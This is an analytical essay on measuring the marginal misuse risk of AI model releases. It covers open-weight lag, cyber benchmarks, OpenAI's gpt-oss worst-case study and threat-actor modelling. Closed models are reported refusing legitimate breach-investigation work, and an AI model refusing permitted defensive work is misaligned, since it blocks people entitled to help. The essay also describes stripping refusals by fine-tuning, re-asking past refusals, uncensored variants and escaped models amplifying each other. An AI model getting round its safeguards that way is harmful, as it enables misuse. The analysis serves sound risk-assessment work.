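The test gives no single answer in the asbestos example. If any two exposures cause cancer, at least four of the five mine owners would have had to protect the worker to prevent it. Any four would do, so there are five smallest groups and no reason to prefer one. Parfit acknowledged the same problem in a case where five people stand on the platform and four would be enough, and said that the test needed a further condition.

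Whether a developer belongs to the group that causes the harm also depends on why it releases its model. In another of Parfit's cases, one person gives a victim a fatal poison, and another then kills the victim painlessly as a side effect of saving someone else. The second would not have acted without the first, so the poisoner alone is responsible for the death. Similarly, a developer that publishes only because an equivalent model is already public would not belong to the group, while one that would have published anyway does. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these developers apart, and both have reason to say that they published only because an equivalent model was already public.

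A developer may still need to do more even if it correctly finds that its own release changes nothing. Parfit held that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could achieve a better result, and should persuade the group to act if they can. For the three companies, that would mean seeking an agreement to withhold all three models.

### Where shares are useful

Shares are useful when a total has to be covered exactly once. Liability is the clearest example, because victims should be compensated for all their losses but not compensated twice. Similarly, an insurer that covered all three equivalent developers and based their premiums on last-arrival risk would collect nothing towards 10 units of expected claims. If it covered the base model's developer and the fine-tuner, it would collect 12 units for 6 units of expected claims. A government that used a levy on AI developers to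 fund defences against misuse would face the same problem.

Calculating the shares would still be difficult. The Shapley value requires an estimate of the harm that each possible group of contributors would cause. With ten developers there are 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and almost all of them are hypothetical. An insurer might settle for a rougher rule, such as dividing the total equally among developers whose models pass the same test of dangerous capability.

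The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If only the three equivalent developers are counted, their shares add up to 10 units. If the attacker, without whom there would be no harm, is also counted, the attacker's Shapley share is 7.5 units and each developer's falls to about 0.83. A criminal court would include the attacker, but a government setting a levy might leave attackers out because they would not pay it.

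None of these shares measures what a developer would achieve by withholding its model. To decide whether to withhold it, the developer needs to know the release's marginal risk or, if several developers can act together, the difference their joint decision would make. A court could therefore reasonably hold one of the three equivalent developers liable for a third of the damage, even though withholding that developer's model alone would have prevented none of it.

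## Whether misusers would have used something else

A developer estimating the marginal risk of a release has to guess what misusers would do without the model. The release adds no misuse risk if they would do the same harm with another model, but it may add a lot if they would fail more often or never try. Someone who compares a release with today's models usually reaches a low estimate by assuming that misusers switch easily. The arguments for a pre-AI baseline and for an absolute limit don't rely on that assumption, so anyone who doubts it has a reason to prefer them.

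### When another model is a real substitute

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay level when a company lowers its safeguards to those of an equally capable competitor:

- Awareness: misusers know about the competitor's risky model.
- Low switching costs: they can move to it with little friction.
- No complementarities: using the two models together gives them no additional benefit.

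They consider the conditions of awareness and low switching costs questionable, and think the condition of no complementarities is unlikely to hold. They were writing about safeguards, but the conditions also apply to publishing weights, because in both cases the developer argues that misusers already have what it is about to give them.

A misuser may not know what the riskier model can do if nobody has publicised it, and may therefore choose a famous model over an obscure one that would work better. If the famous model's developer then drops its safeguards, the misuser is more likely to succeed, even though a better tool was already available. This matters less for a state agency that follows AI research and probably knows its options than for a lone criminal who may know only the models in the news.

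Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases. The exceptions include models that need a lot of computing power or are hard to connect to other software. They also expect relatively high switching costs for moving from a closed model to an open one. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. If another developer published a model with the same capabilities that ran on a laptop, it would add risk even if it scored no higher on any test. Switching costs can also fall after a release. The model's page on the download site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 quantisations, versions that store the weights less precisely to save memory.

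The condition about complementarities matters most for the theory, because when it fails, other models can make a release more dangerous. Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which argues that models that are safe individually may not be safe together, since each can supply a strength that the other lacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has two stages and that an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, for a 1% chance of success overall. An existing model raises the chance for the first stage to 50%, and a new model does the same for the second. Either model alone raises the overall chance to 5%, but the two together raise it to 25%. The new model therefore adds 4 percentage points without the existing model and 20 with it. The existing model makes the risk added by the release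 five times as large, but a developer that looked only for substitutes would expect it to reduce that risk.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

Substitutes matter less when the harm comes from ordinary use, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it.

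Each additional risky model adds another chance of loss of control. More speculatively, several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks, and they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than a proprietary release does. Their finding is compatible with the earlier position, which concerns how many risky models people run rather than how a developer releases a given model. Publishing could still increase the risk if it led people to run many more copies than the developer would have hosted.

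Tse and colleagues expect open weights to change accident risks. Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training without meaning to. When many applications use the same base model, they share its flaws and may fail together. People who rely on this model are not protected just because another base model exists.

### Counting substitutes and time

The substitution argument can reduce an estimate of marginal risk. Suppose attackers attempt some serious crime twenty times a year and 1% of the attempts succeed, and a new open-weight model would raise the success rate to 3%. If nobody had a substitute, the release would add 0.4 successful attacks a year (2% of twenty).

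Now suppose that 70% of the attackers already have an equally good model and use it. Their fourteen attempts succeed 3% of the time with or without the release. The release affects only the other six attempts, so it adds 0.12 successes a year. If somebody else would publish an equal open-weight model six months later, and the remaining attackers would adopt it at once, the release makes a difference only for those six months and adds 0.06 successes in total.

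The estimate has fallen from 0.4 every year to 0.06 once, without any change in what the model can do. The assumptions about attackers therefore need as much scrutiny as the test results. Changing them one at a time gives these figures:

| Assumption | Extra successes before the equal model arrives |
|---|---|
| 70% of attackers have and use an equal substitute | 0.06 |
| Only half of that 70% know what their substitute can do | 0.13 |
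| The equal model takes two years to arrive, not six months | 0.24 |
| Publicity about the release draws in ten more attempts a year | 0.21 |

The last row is easy to overlook because people who make the substitution argument usually treat the number of attempts as fixed. If people attempt a crime only because they heard about a powerful free model, all of their successes count towards the release's marginal risk. In the table, five additional attempts in six months, at a 3% success rate, add 0.15 expected successes to the original 0.06.

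How much 0.06 matters depends on the severity of the crime. It amounts to an expected loss of $6,000 for a fraud that costs a company $100,000, and to 60,000 expected deaths for an attack that could kill a million people.

The timing argument also treats every six months of access as equally risky. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the delay between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. An early release shortens that time, so the months of access it adds may be riskier than average. The calculation also assumes that the release doesn't prompt the rival to publish sooner.

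### How soon an equal open model would arrive

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how long misusers would otherwise have to wait for a comparable model. If open-weight models usually match the best closed ones after six months, releasing the weights of a model as capable as today's best closed ones would give misusers those capabilities about six months early.

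Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index of benchmark scores to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags at launch, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

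Other measures of general ability fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) puts the average since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models could handle.

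The gap appears somewhat longer for cyberattacks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that gap for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. AISI had earlier found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these results don't show that the gap has widened again.

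The six-month waiting time in the invented example is therefore plausible for cyberattacks, but only if the developer publishes a model close to the best closed one. A model that matches the best open-weight one already has an equal substitute, so its waiting time is zero. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If one of them published a model well ahead of every public competitor, misusers could have it for much longer before an equal became available.

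A developer also can't predict from these figures alone when a rival will catch up. By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart. But this is the time between the dates when closed models reached those two scores, so it doesn't mean that Amazon will match Kimi K3.1 Pro in three months. Past lags also depended on companies choosing to publish their models. If those companies started keeping their best models private, the next equal open-weight model might take years.

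### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in usefulness

A misuser needs a model that can do a particular job, and cares little how it ranks. Suppose the best open and closed models score 65 and 90 on some test. For an attack that requires a score of 60, the open model is a complete substitute for the closed one, although it is far behind. If the attack requires 70, the open model is no substitute, and a release that raises the best open score to 72 matters a great deal. Real abilities don't have such sharp cut-offs, but a small improvement can still matter more than a large one.

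In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, despite being months behind the best closed models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Someone planning that kind of attack would have little reason to care that a better closed model existed.

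The gap also varies by skill. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether they can turn flaws into working attacks, it completed 130 of 869 tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for Sol. Averaging the two results would hide that GLM-5.3 was a good substitute for finding known flaws but a poor one for turning them into attacks.

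Even tests of the same broad skill can give different results. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer such simulations and partly because it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A misuser who could do the planning might get more out of the model than its score on the longer test suggests.

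Public benchmarks may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with tests whose questions are secret, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the secret tests may overstate the gap, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and some hosts run them badly.

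A lag in months also leaves out differences in price. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could try about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed about 76% of the time. But more tries wouldn't help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step. The simulations also had no defenders watching the network, and real defenders might notice 70 failed attacks.

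### When a closed model can stand in for an open one

All these lags are between an open-weight model and a closed one that scores at least as well. But a misuser could use the closed model instead only if its safeguards are easy to get around, and evidence on refusals suggests that the two kinds of model differ greatly.

The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them, and it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. The open-weight models AISI tested rarely refused, and when they did, AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A closed model is also riskier for a criminal to use, even when it answers, because its host can monitor and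 ban users.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the only existing model of equal capability is closed, and one attacker in ten can get around its safeguards. Two of the twenty attempts then already have the higher success rate, and the release affects the other eighteen, adding 0.36 successes a year. If nine attackers in ten can get around the safeguards, the release adds only 0.04. A developer that cites a competitor's closed model as a reason to publish therefore needs evidence about that model's safeguards as well as its scores.

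When closed developers improve their safeguards, the marginal risk of publishing the weights of an equally capable model goes up, because fewer misusers have an alternative. The improvement can also come after the weights are published. Misusers who could exploit a weakness in a hosted model in January may find it fixed by March, while the published weights are still on people's computers. An assessor who counts the hosted model as a permanent substitute will underestimate the release's effect.

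Safeguards can make closed models poor substitutes for open ones, for defenders as well as misusers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American frontier models refused to help. Anyone who counts the misuse that closed models prevent should also count the legitimate work they block.

### Publishing now, later or only to some

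A developer that decides not to release a model today may release it two weeks later or offer it to selected users, so a world without that release often still contains the model in some form. The release of GLM-5.3 is an example.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks, but the *GLM-5.3* model card states that its cyber skills "developed faster than we expected".

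Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, add that the company widened access and opened the API after these partners had evaluated the model, and that it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. They argue that the relevant question is often which release channel to use, and that staged or vetted access keeps many of the benefits of openness.

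*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent one, which requires organisations to register before using the models with the strongest hacking skills. Z.AI therefore had at least three options: publish at once, publish after two weeks, or keep the strongest abilities behind registration indefinitely. The marginal risk of its choice depends on which of the other two it would have chosen instead.

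In the invented example, where the release adds 0.12 successes a year, a two-week delay shortens the period of misuse and so prevents only about 0.005 of a success. Most of the benefit of such a short delay comes from what people do during it, such as repairing flaws the model has found. According to Axios, Z.AI said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for more. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly fixes reach users, and the Firefox test suggests that some arrive only after a capable attacker could have exploited the flaw.

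Keeping the model behind registration would have changed more, at least for some kinds of misuse. The best evidence on substitutes comes from Z.AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. Kimi K3 was nearly as good at finding known flaws, scoring 80.0% on CyberGym to GLM-5.3's 84.5%, so the release added little for misusers who only wanted to find flaws. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building working attacks, completing 70 ExploitGym tasks in six hours to GLM-5.3's 130, so misusers who wanted to exploit flaws gained considerably more from the release.

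On October 16, Lee and Barry still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills. If Z.AI kept to its schedule, the weights had been public since about August 28, so no other open-weight model had matched it overall for at least seven weeks. That is a minimum estimate of how much earlier the release made this level of skill available, assuming other developers would have published the same models on the same dates if Z.AI had kept its weights private.

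## Whether later fine-tuning counts as part of the release

The comparison of GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 treats each model as fixed, but misusers can change a model once its weights are public. They can train it to stop refusing requests, teach it a specialised skill, or download a version that somebody else has already changed. An assessor therefore has to decide whether to measure the release's risk by the version the developer published, the most dangerous version anybody could make from it, or a mix of versions weighted by how likely each is.

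### Three boundaries

Life-cycle assessors make a similar choice. A cradle-to-gate assessment stops when the product leaves the factory, while a cradle-to-grave assessment continues through use and disposal. A steelmaker can reasonably stop at the gate because it doesn't know whether its steel will end up in a bridge or a washing machine. Someone choosing between two refrigerators needs a cradle-to-grave assessment, since the one made in the cleaner factory may use more electricity over the next fifteen years.

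One approach is to count only what the published version of a model can do. The developer can test that version, and other people remain answerable for their own changes. The EU's Code of Practice divides duties in roughly this way. As Tse and colleagues describe it, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider" once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But assigning duties doesn't measure what the release changed. A hosted model and an open-weight model with the same refusal rate look the same under this approach, although users can remove the refusals far more easily from the open-weight one.

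Tse and colleagues would instead judge an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced actor could get from it. The developer can't withdraw the weights if its estimate is too low, and if even the strongest version would be harmless, the developer doesn't have to predict what anybody will do. The drawback is that this treats a possible version as if it were certain to exist, like a life-cycle assessment that assumes every family car is driven as much as a taxi.

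The expected mix fits the definition of marginal risk best, because expected harm is an average over outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would enable 1 unit of harm a year as published, 4 if the most dangerous version in circulation only lacked refusals, and 20 if that version also had specialist training. If the chances of these outcomes are 60%, 35% and 5%, the expected harm is 0.6 + 1.4 + 1, or 3 units. Before subtracting any baseline, the assessor would estimate 1 unit for the model as published, 20 for the worst case, or 3 for the expected mix. The least likely version accounts for a third of the average, so a small error in its probability can change the estimate substantially, and nobody has reliable data on such probabilities.

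### OpenAI's test of its own models

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Other developers had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which revealed little about what a determined attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained unreleased versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there.

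Their imaginary attacker has technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover. The attacker is therefore probably limited more by expertise than by money.

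The researchers compared their fine-tuned models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

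The study and the model card together give these results:

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Median expert: 42% | Every model scored lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished procedures | Expert at the 80th percentile: 36.4% | Every model scored lower, but gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models |
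| Tacit knowledge: facts known mainly to practitioners | Expert at the 80th percentile: 63%; experts' most common answers: 80% | Every model beat the first figure and none beat the second |
| Gryphon: long answers about creating biological threats | Experts: about 20% | The published gpt-oss refused and scored 0%; the fine-tuned version beat the experts and roughly matched the other open models |
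| Professional hacking challenges | None | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five practice networks | None | Every model scored 0% without hints |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores, mainly because the model stopped refusing and got better at searching the web. It did little to improve performance on the cybersecurity tasks. The published model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

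OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, and said this contributed to its decision to publish. In the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the researchers wrote that they believed the "net new harm" from the release was limited. That is a larger claim, because they had measured test scores rather than harm.

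### What the conclusion depends on

OpenAI's conclusion combines an estimate of the worst case, a comparison with a closed model and a comparison with open models, and any one of these could be wrong even if the other two are right.

The worst-case estimate assumes that a real attacker could not do much better than OpenAI did. This is plausible, since few attackers have comparable training tools. But the researchers say they may have fallen short of the worst case because they had little specialised data, used fairly simple software around the model, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

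METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for "High". METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also pointed out a gap in the threat model, which would exclude a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published its own weights for others to use. OpenAI's worst case is therefore the most that one attacker with a limited budget could do, and a series of developers, each building on the last, might do more.

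The comparison with o3 is an argument about absolute risk, namely that gpt-oss is below "High" because it is generally weaker than o3, which is itself below "High". The argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and o3 was a close case. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but kept it. o3 also fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench. But OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds even with METR, so outsiders can't check how close o3 came to "High".

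Even if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, the same capability carries more risk in an open-weight model, because OpenAI can monitor and ban people who misuse o3. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If so, an open-weight model slightly weaker than a borderline closed model may still cross the threshold.

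Only the comparison with other open-weight models estimates marginal risk. For that comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, most of which also lacked web browsing. The researchers acknowledge that this underestimated the competitors' worst case. Suppose, with invented scores, that fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 50 to 60 while a competitor scores 55 without it. The release seems to add 5 points, but it adds nothing if the same training would raise the competitor to 62. The unequal treatment probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

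Models with equal scores could still differ in how much effort it takes to switch to them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* did not measure how easy each model is to fine-tune or run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, and the smaller runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The baseline also changed during OpenAI's evaluation. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Within a short time, these releases had reduced the apparent marginal risk of gpt-oss, though the model itself had not changed.

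### How the comparisons have aged

In August 2025, no model could break into OpenAI's practice networks unaided. Within a year, open-weight models were making progress on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

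A developer can no longer treat "weaker than the best closed model" as evidence that a model is safe, because *TamperBench* (2026) notes that leading closed-model developers have warned that their own models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology when it published gpt-oss, so comparing gpt-oss with the older o3 was more informative.

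The gpt-oss models probably add less risk now than they did in 2025, because people who want to misuse a model can now choose stronger open-weight ones. But the 2025 estimate of the worst case for gpt-oss may now be too low, since an attacker could fine-tune the models with better data and software than OpenAI had at the time.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, similarly assessed its Inkling and Inkling-Small models in 2026. It fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, compared with existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and the company concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk. Its worst-case test seems narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not training the models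 to be better at biology or hacking.

### How long safeguards last

Whether to count later fine-tuning matters most when a model is much more dangerous without its safeguards. On the Gryphon questions, the published gpt-oss scored 0% and the fine-tuned version scored more than 20%. The two versions differed very little on the hacking tests because the published model hadn't refused those tasks. Tse and colleagues cite research by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) showing that the gap widens as models get larger. If that continues, leaving out later fine-tuning will understate the danger most for the largest models.

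Recent evidence gives developers little reason to expect refusals to survive fine-tuning. OpenAI brought its model's refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities, and Thinking Machines does not regard refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights. Tse and colleagues report that a little further training can often undo the effects of current methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge, and that some evaluations have overstated the durability of these defences.

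Earlier studies of how well models resist tampering are hard to compare because they used different attacks, threat models and measures. *TamperBench* therefore puts 21 open-weight models through the same nine attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no tests of tamper resistance in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models, and says it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to hinder misuse meaningfully.

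Filtering the training data looks more promising, because later training can't uncover knowledge that the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without documents related to biological threats. These models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, while their general knowledge remained intact. The filtering also held up unusually well against attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in.

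OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved the amount of certain biology data used to train gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. The two findings are compatible, since a model can still learn plenty from half of a large body of biology data. OpenAI thought its result might mean that attackers would gain little by adding biology data back, but did not test this.

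Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for instance through a search tool. Thinking Machines adds that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Filtering is probably less useful against cyberattacks, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming.

### What tools and cheaper computing add

A model can become more useful to a misuser even if nobody changes its weights. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of AI progress to techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to answer a question. gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. Access to tools raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of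 expert knowledge, from 14.9% to 19%.

Extra computing helped much less with the dangerous tasks. Having the model answer biology questions repeatedly and choosing the most common answer made no difference, and none of the additional methods OpenAI tried for hacking raised scores by more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps afford that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably attract attention.

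These results depend on the prices and software of 2025. If computing became ten times cheaper, fine-tuning that once cost $1 million would cost $100,000, and many more people could afford it. An assessor who defines the attacker by a budget should also give a date, because the same budget buys a stronger attack every year.

### One modifier, many users

The difficulty of modifying a model matters less when one person can modify it and share the result. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models without changing them, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user may be unable to retrain a frontier model but can download a version that a professional team has retrained and published. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

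Suppose 50 teams could make a dangerous version of some model and each has a 5% chance of publishing one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so the dangerous version would probably become public even if almost every team behaved responsibly. In the earlier example, if the specialist version has a 92% chance of circulating and the two milder cases have 4% each, the expected harm rises from 3 units to 18.6, close to the worst case of 20. The real chance could be much lower if the teams all have the same reason not to publish, such as a law against it.

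Hardware still limits who benefits, because a modified version of a model as large as GLM-5.3 is usually about as hard to run as the original. Hardware is hardly a limit for a model as small as gpt-oss-20b.

Derivative models can also lead to double counting. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case study covered them too, because it had trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This makes sense if the study found the strongest version anyone could make, since a harmless variant then adds no risk. Attributing the full worst case to both releases would count the same risk twice, just as a base model and a fine-tune can each appear to account for all of the harm they cause together.

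### A boundary based on foreseeability

The following rule is an original proposal, not one taken from the literature. An assessor would count a later version of a model, or a later use of it with better tools, as an effect of the release if it meets two conditions:

- At the time of release, a competent assessor could have foreseen that someone would probably, or at least plausibly, produce something of that kind within the period under study.
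- Without the release, misusers would have had nothing equivalent, or would have had it only later.

The assessor would weight each version by its probability. If misusers would have obtained an equivalent later anyway, the assessor would count only the harm done before then.

For gpt-oss, the rule clearly includes versions without refusals, because people had already made them from earlier open models. It also includes the specialist versions that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would make, weighted by their probability. OpenAI left out METR's biology start-up, but it counts too, because people commonly use open weights to adapt a model to specialised work. But if the start-up could have built an equally dangerous model from Kimi K2, the harm from its model doesn't count under the second condition.

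Inkling is a harder case. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Inkling is not a derivative model in the usual sense, because nobody made it by modifying Kimi's weights, so a boundary drawn around derivatives would leave out this connection. The foreseeability rule would include it, since Kimi's developer could have expected others to train on its model's output. But Thinking Machines could probably have used another model's data, in which case little or none of Inkling's risk should be attributed to Kimi's release. Without the second condition, the boundary could expand until every early release was assigned the risk of all the models that came after it.

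The rule refers to a competent assessor so that a developer can't reduce the risk it counts by failing to investigate, but competent assessors disagree. In August 2025, some might have expected open-weight models to produce working browser attacks within about a year, while others would have thought it unlikely. The rule also leaves out harm that nobody foresaw, which someone looking back at a release should include, so it suits a decision about whether to publish a model better than a history of what followed.

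A developer can avoid estimating how likely each version is to circulate if the strongest foreseeable version would add almost nothing to the strongest version of what misusers already have, and would be no easier to use. OpenAI made roughly this argument for publishing gpt-oss, although the company did not fine-tune the competing models. If the strongest version would add a great deal, the developer has to estimate how likely it is to circulate. One person willing to make the modifications is enough, so a developer that considers circulation unlikely should explain what would stop every such person.

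## How a gain in capability becomes expected harm

A developer may know which versions of its model will circulate and how each scores on tests of dangerous skills, and still have no estimate of harm. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival models by score, and most company thresholds also refer to what a model can do. To estimate deaths or financial losses from a score, an assessor has to know who would misuse the model, how often they would try and what would happen if they succeeded.

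*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies four quantities for each kind of attack. Attackers differ, so an assessor can do the sum separately for each type and add the results:

expected harm per year = sum over types of attacker of (number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success)

Marginal risk is expected harm with the release minus expected harm without it. A release can change any of the four quantities. It may make each attempt more likely to work, and it may also prompt more people to try or let them attempt something worse. If it doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected harm quadruples.

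### Why the type of attacker matters

The following figures are invented. "Attempts" combines the number of attackers with how often each one tries.

| Type of attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success, without and with the release | Damage per success | Harm added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 50 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 100 units | 5 units |
| Small trained teams | 2 | 5%, 8% | 1,000 units | 60 units |
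| State programmes | 0.1 | 60%, 61% | 10,000 units | 10 units |

The release doubles the novices' chance of success, the largest relative gain, yet novices account for only 5 of the 75 units of added harm. An experiment that recruited only novices would miss more than nine tenths of that harm. If novices made 1,000 attempts a year instead of 50, they would add 100 units, more than everyone else combined.

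Developers often describe the attacker only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while xAI wrote only of "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

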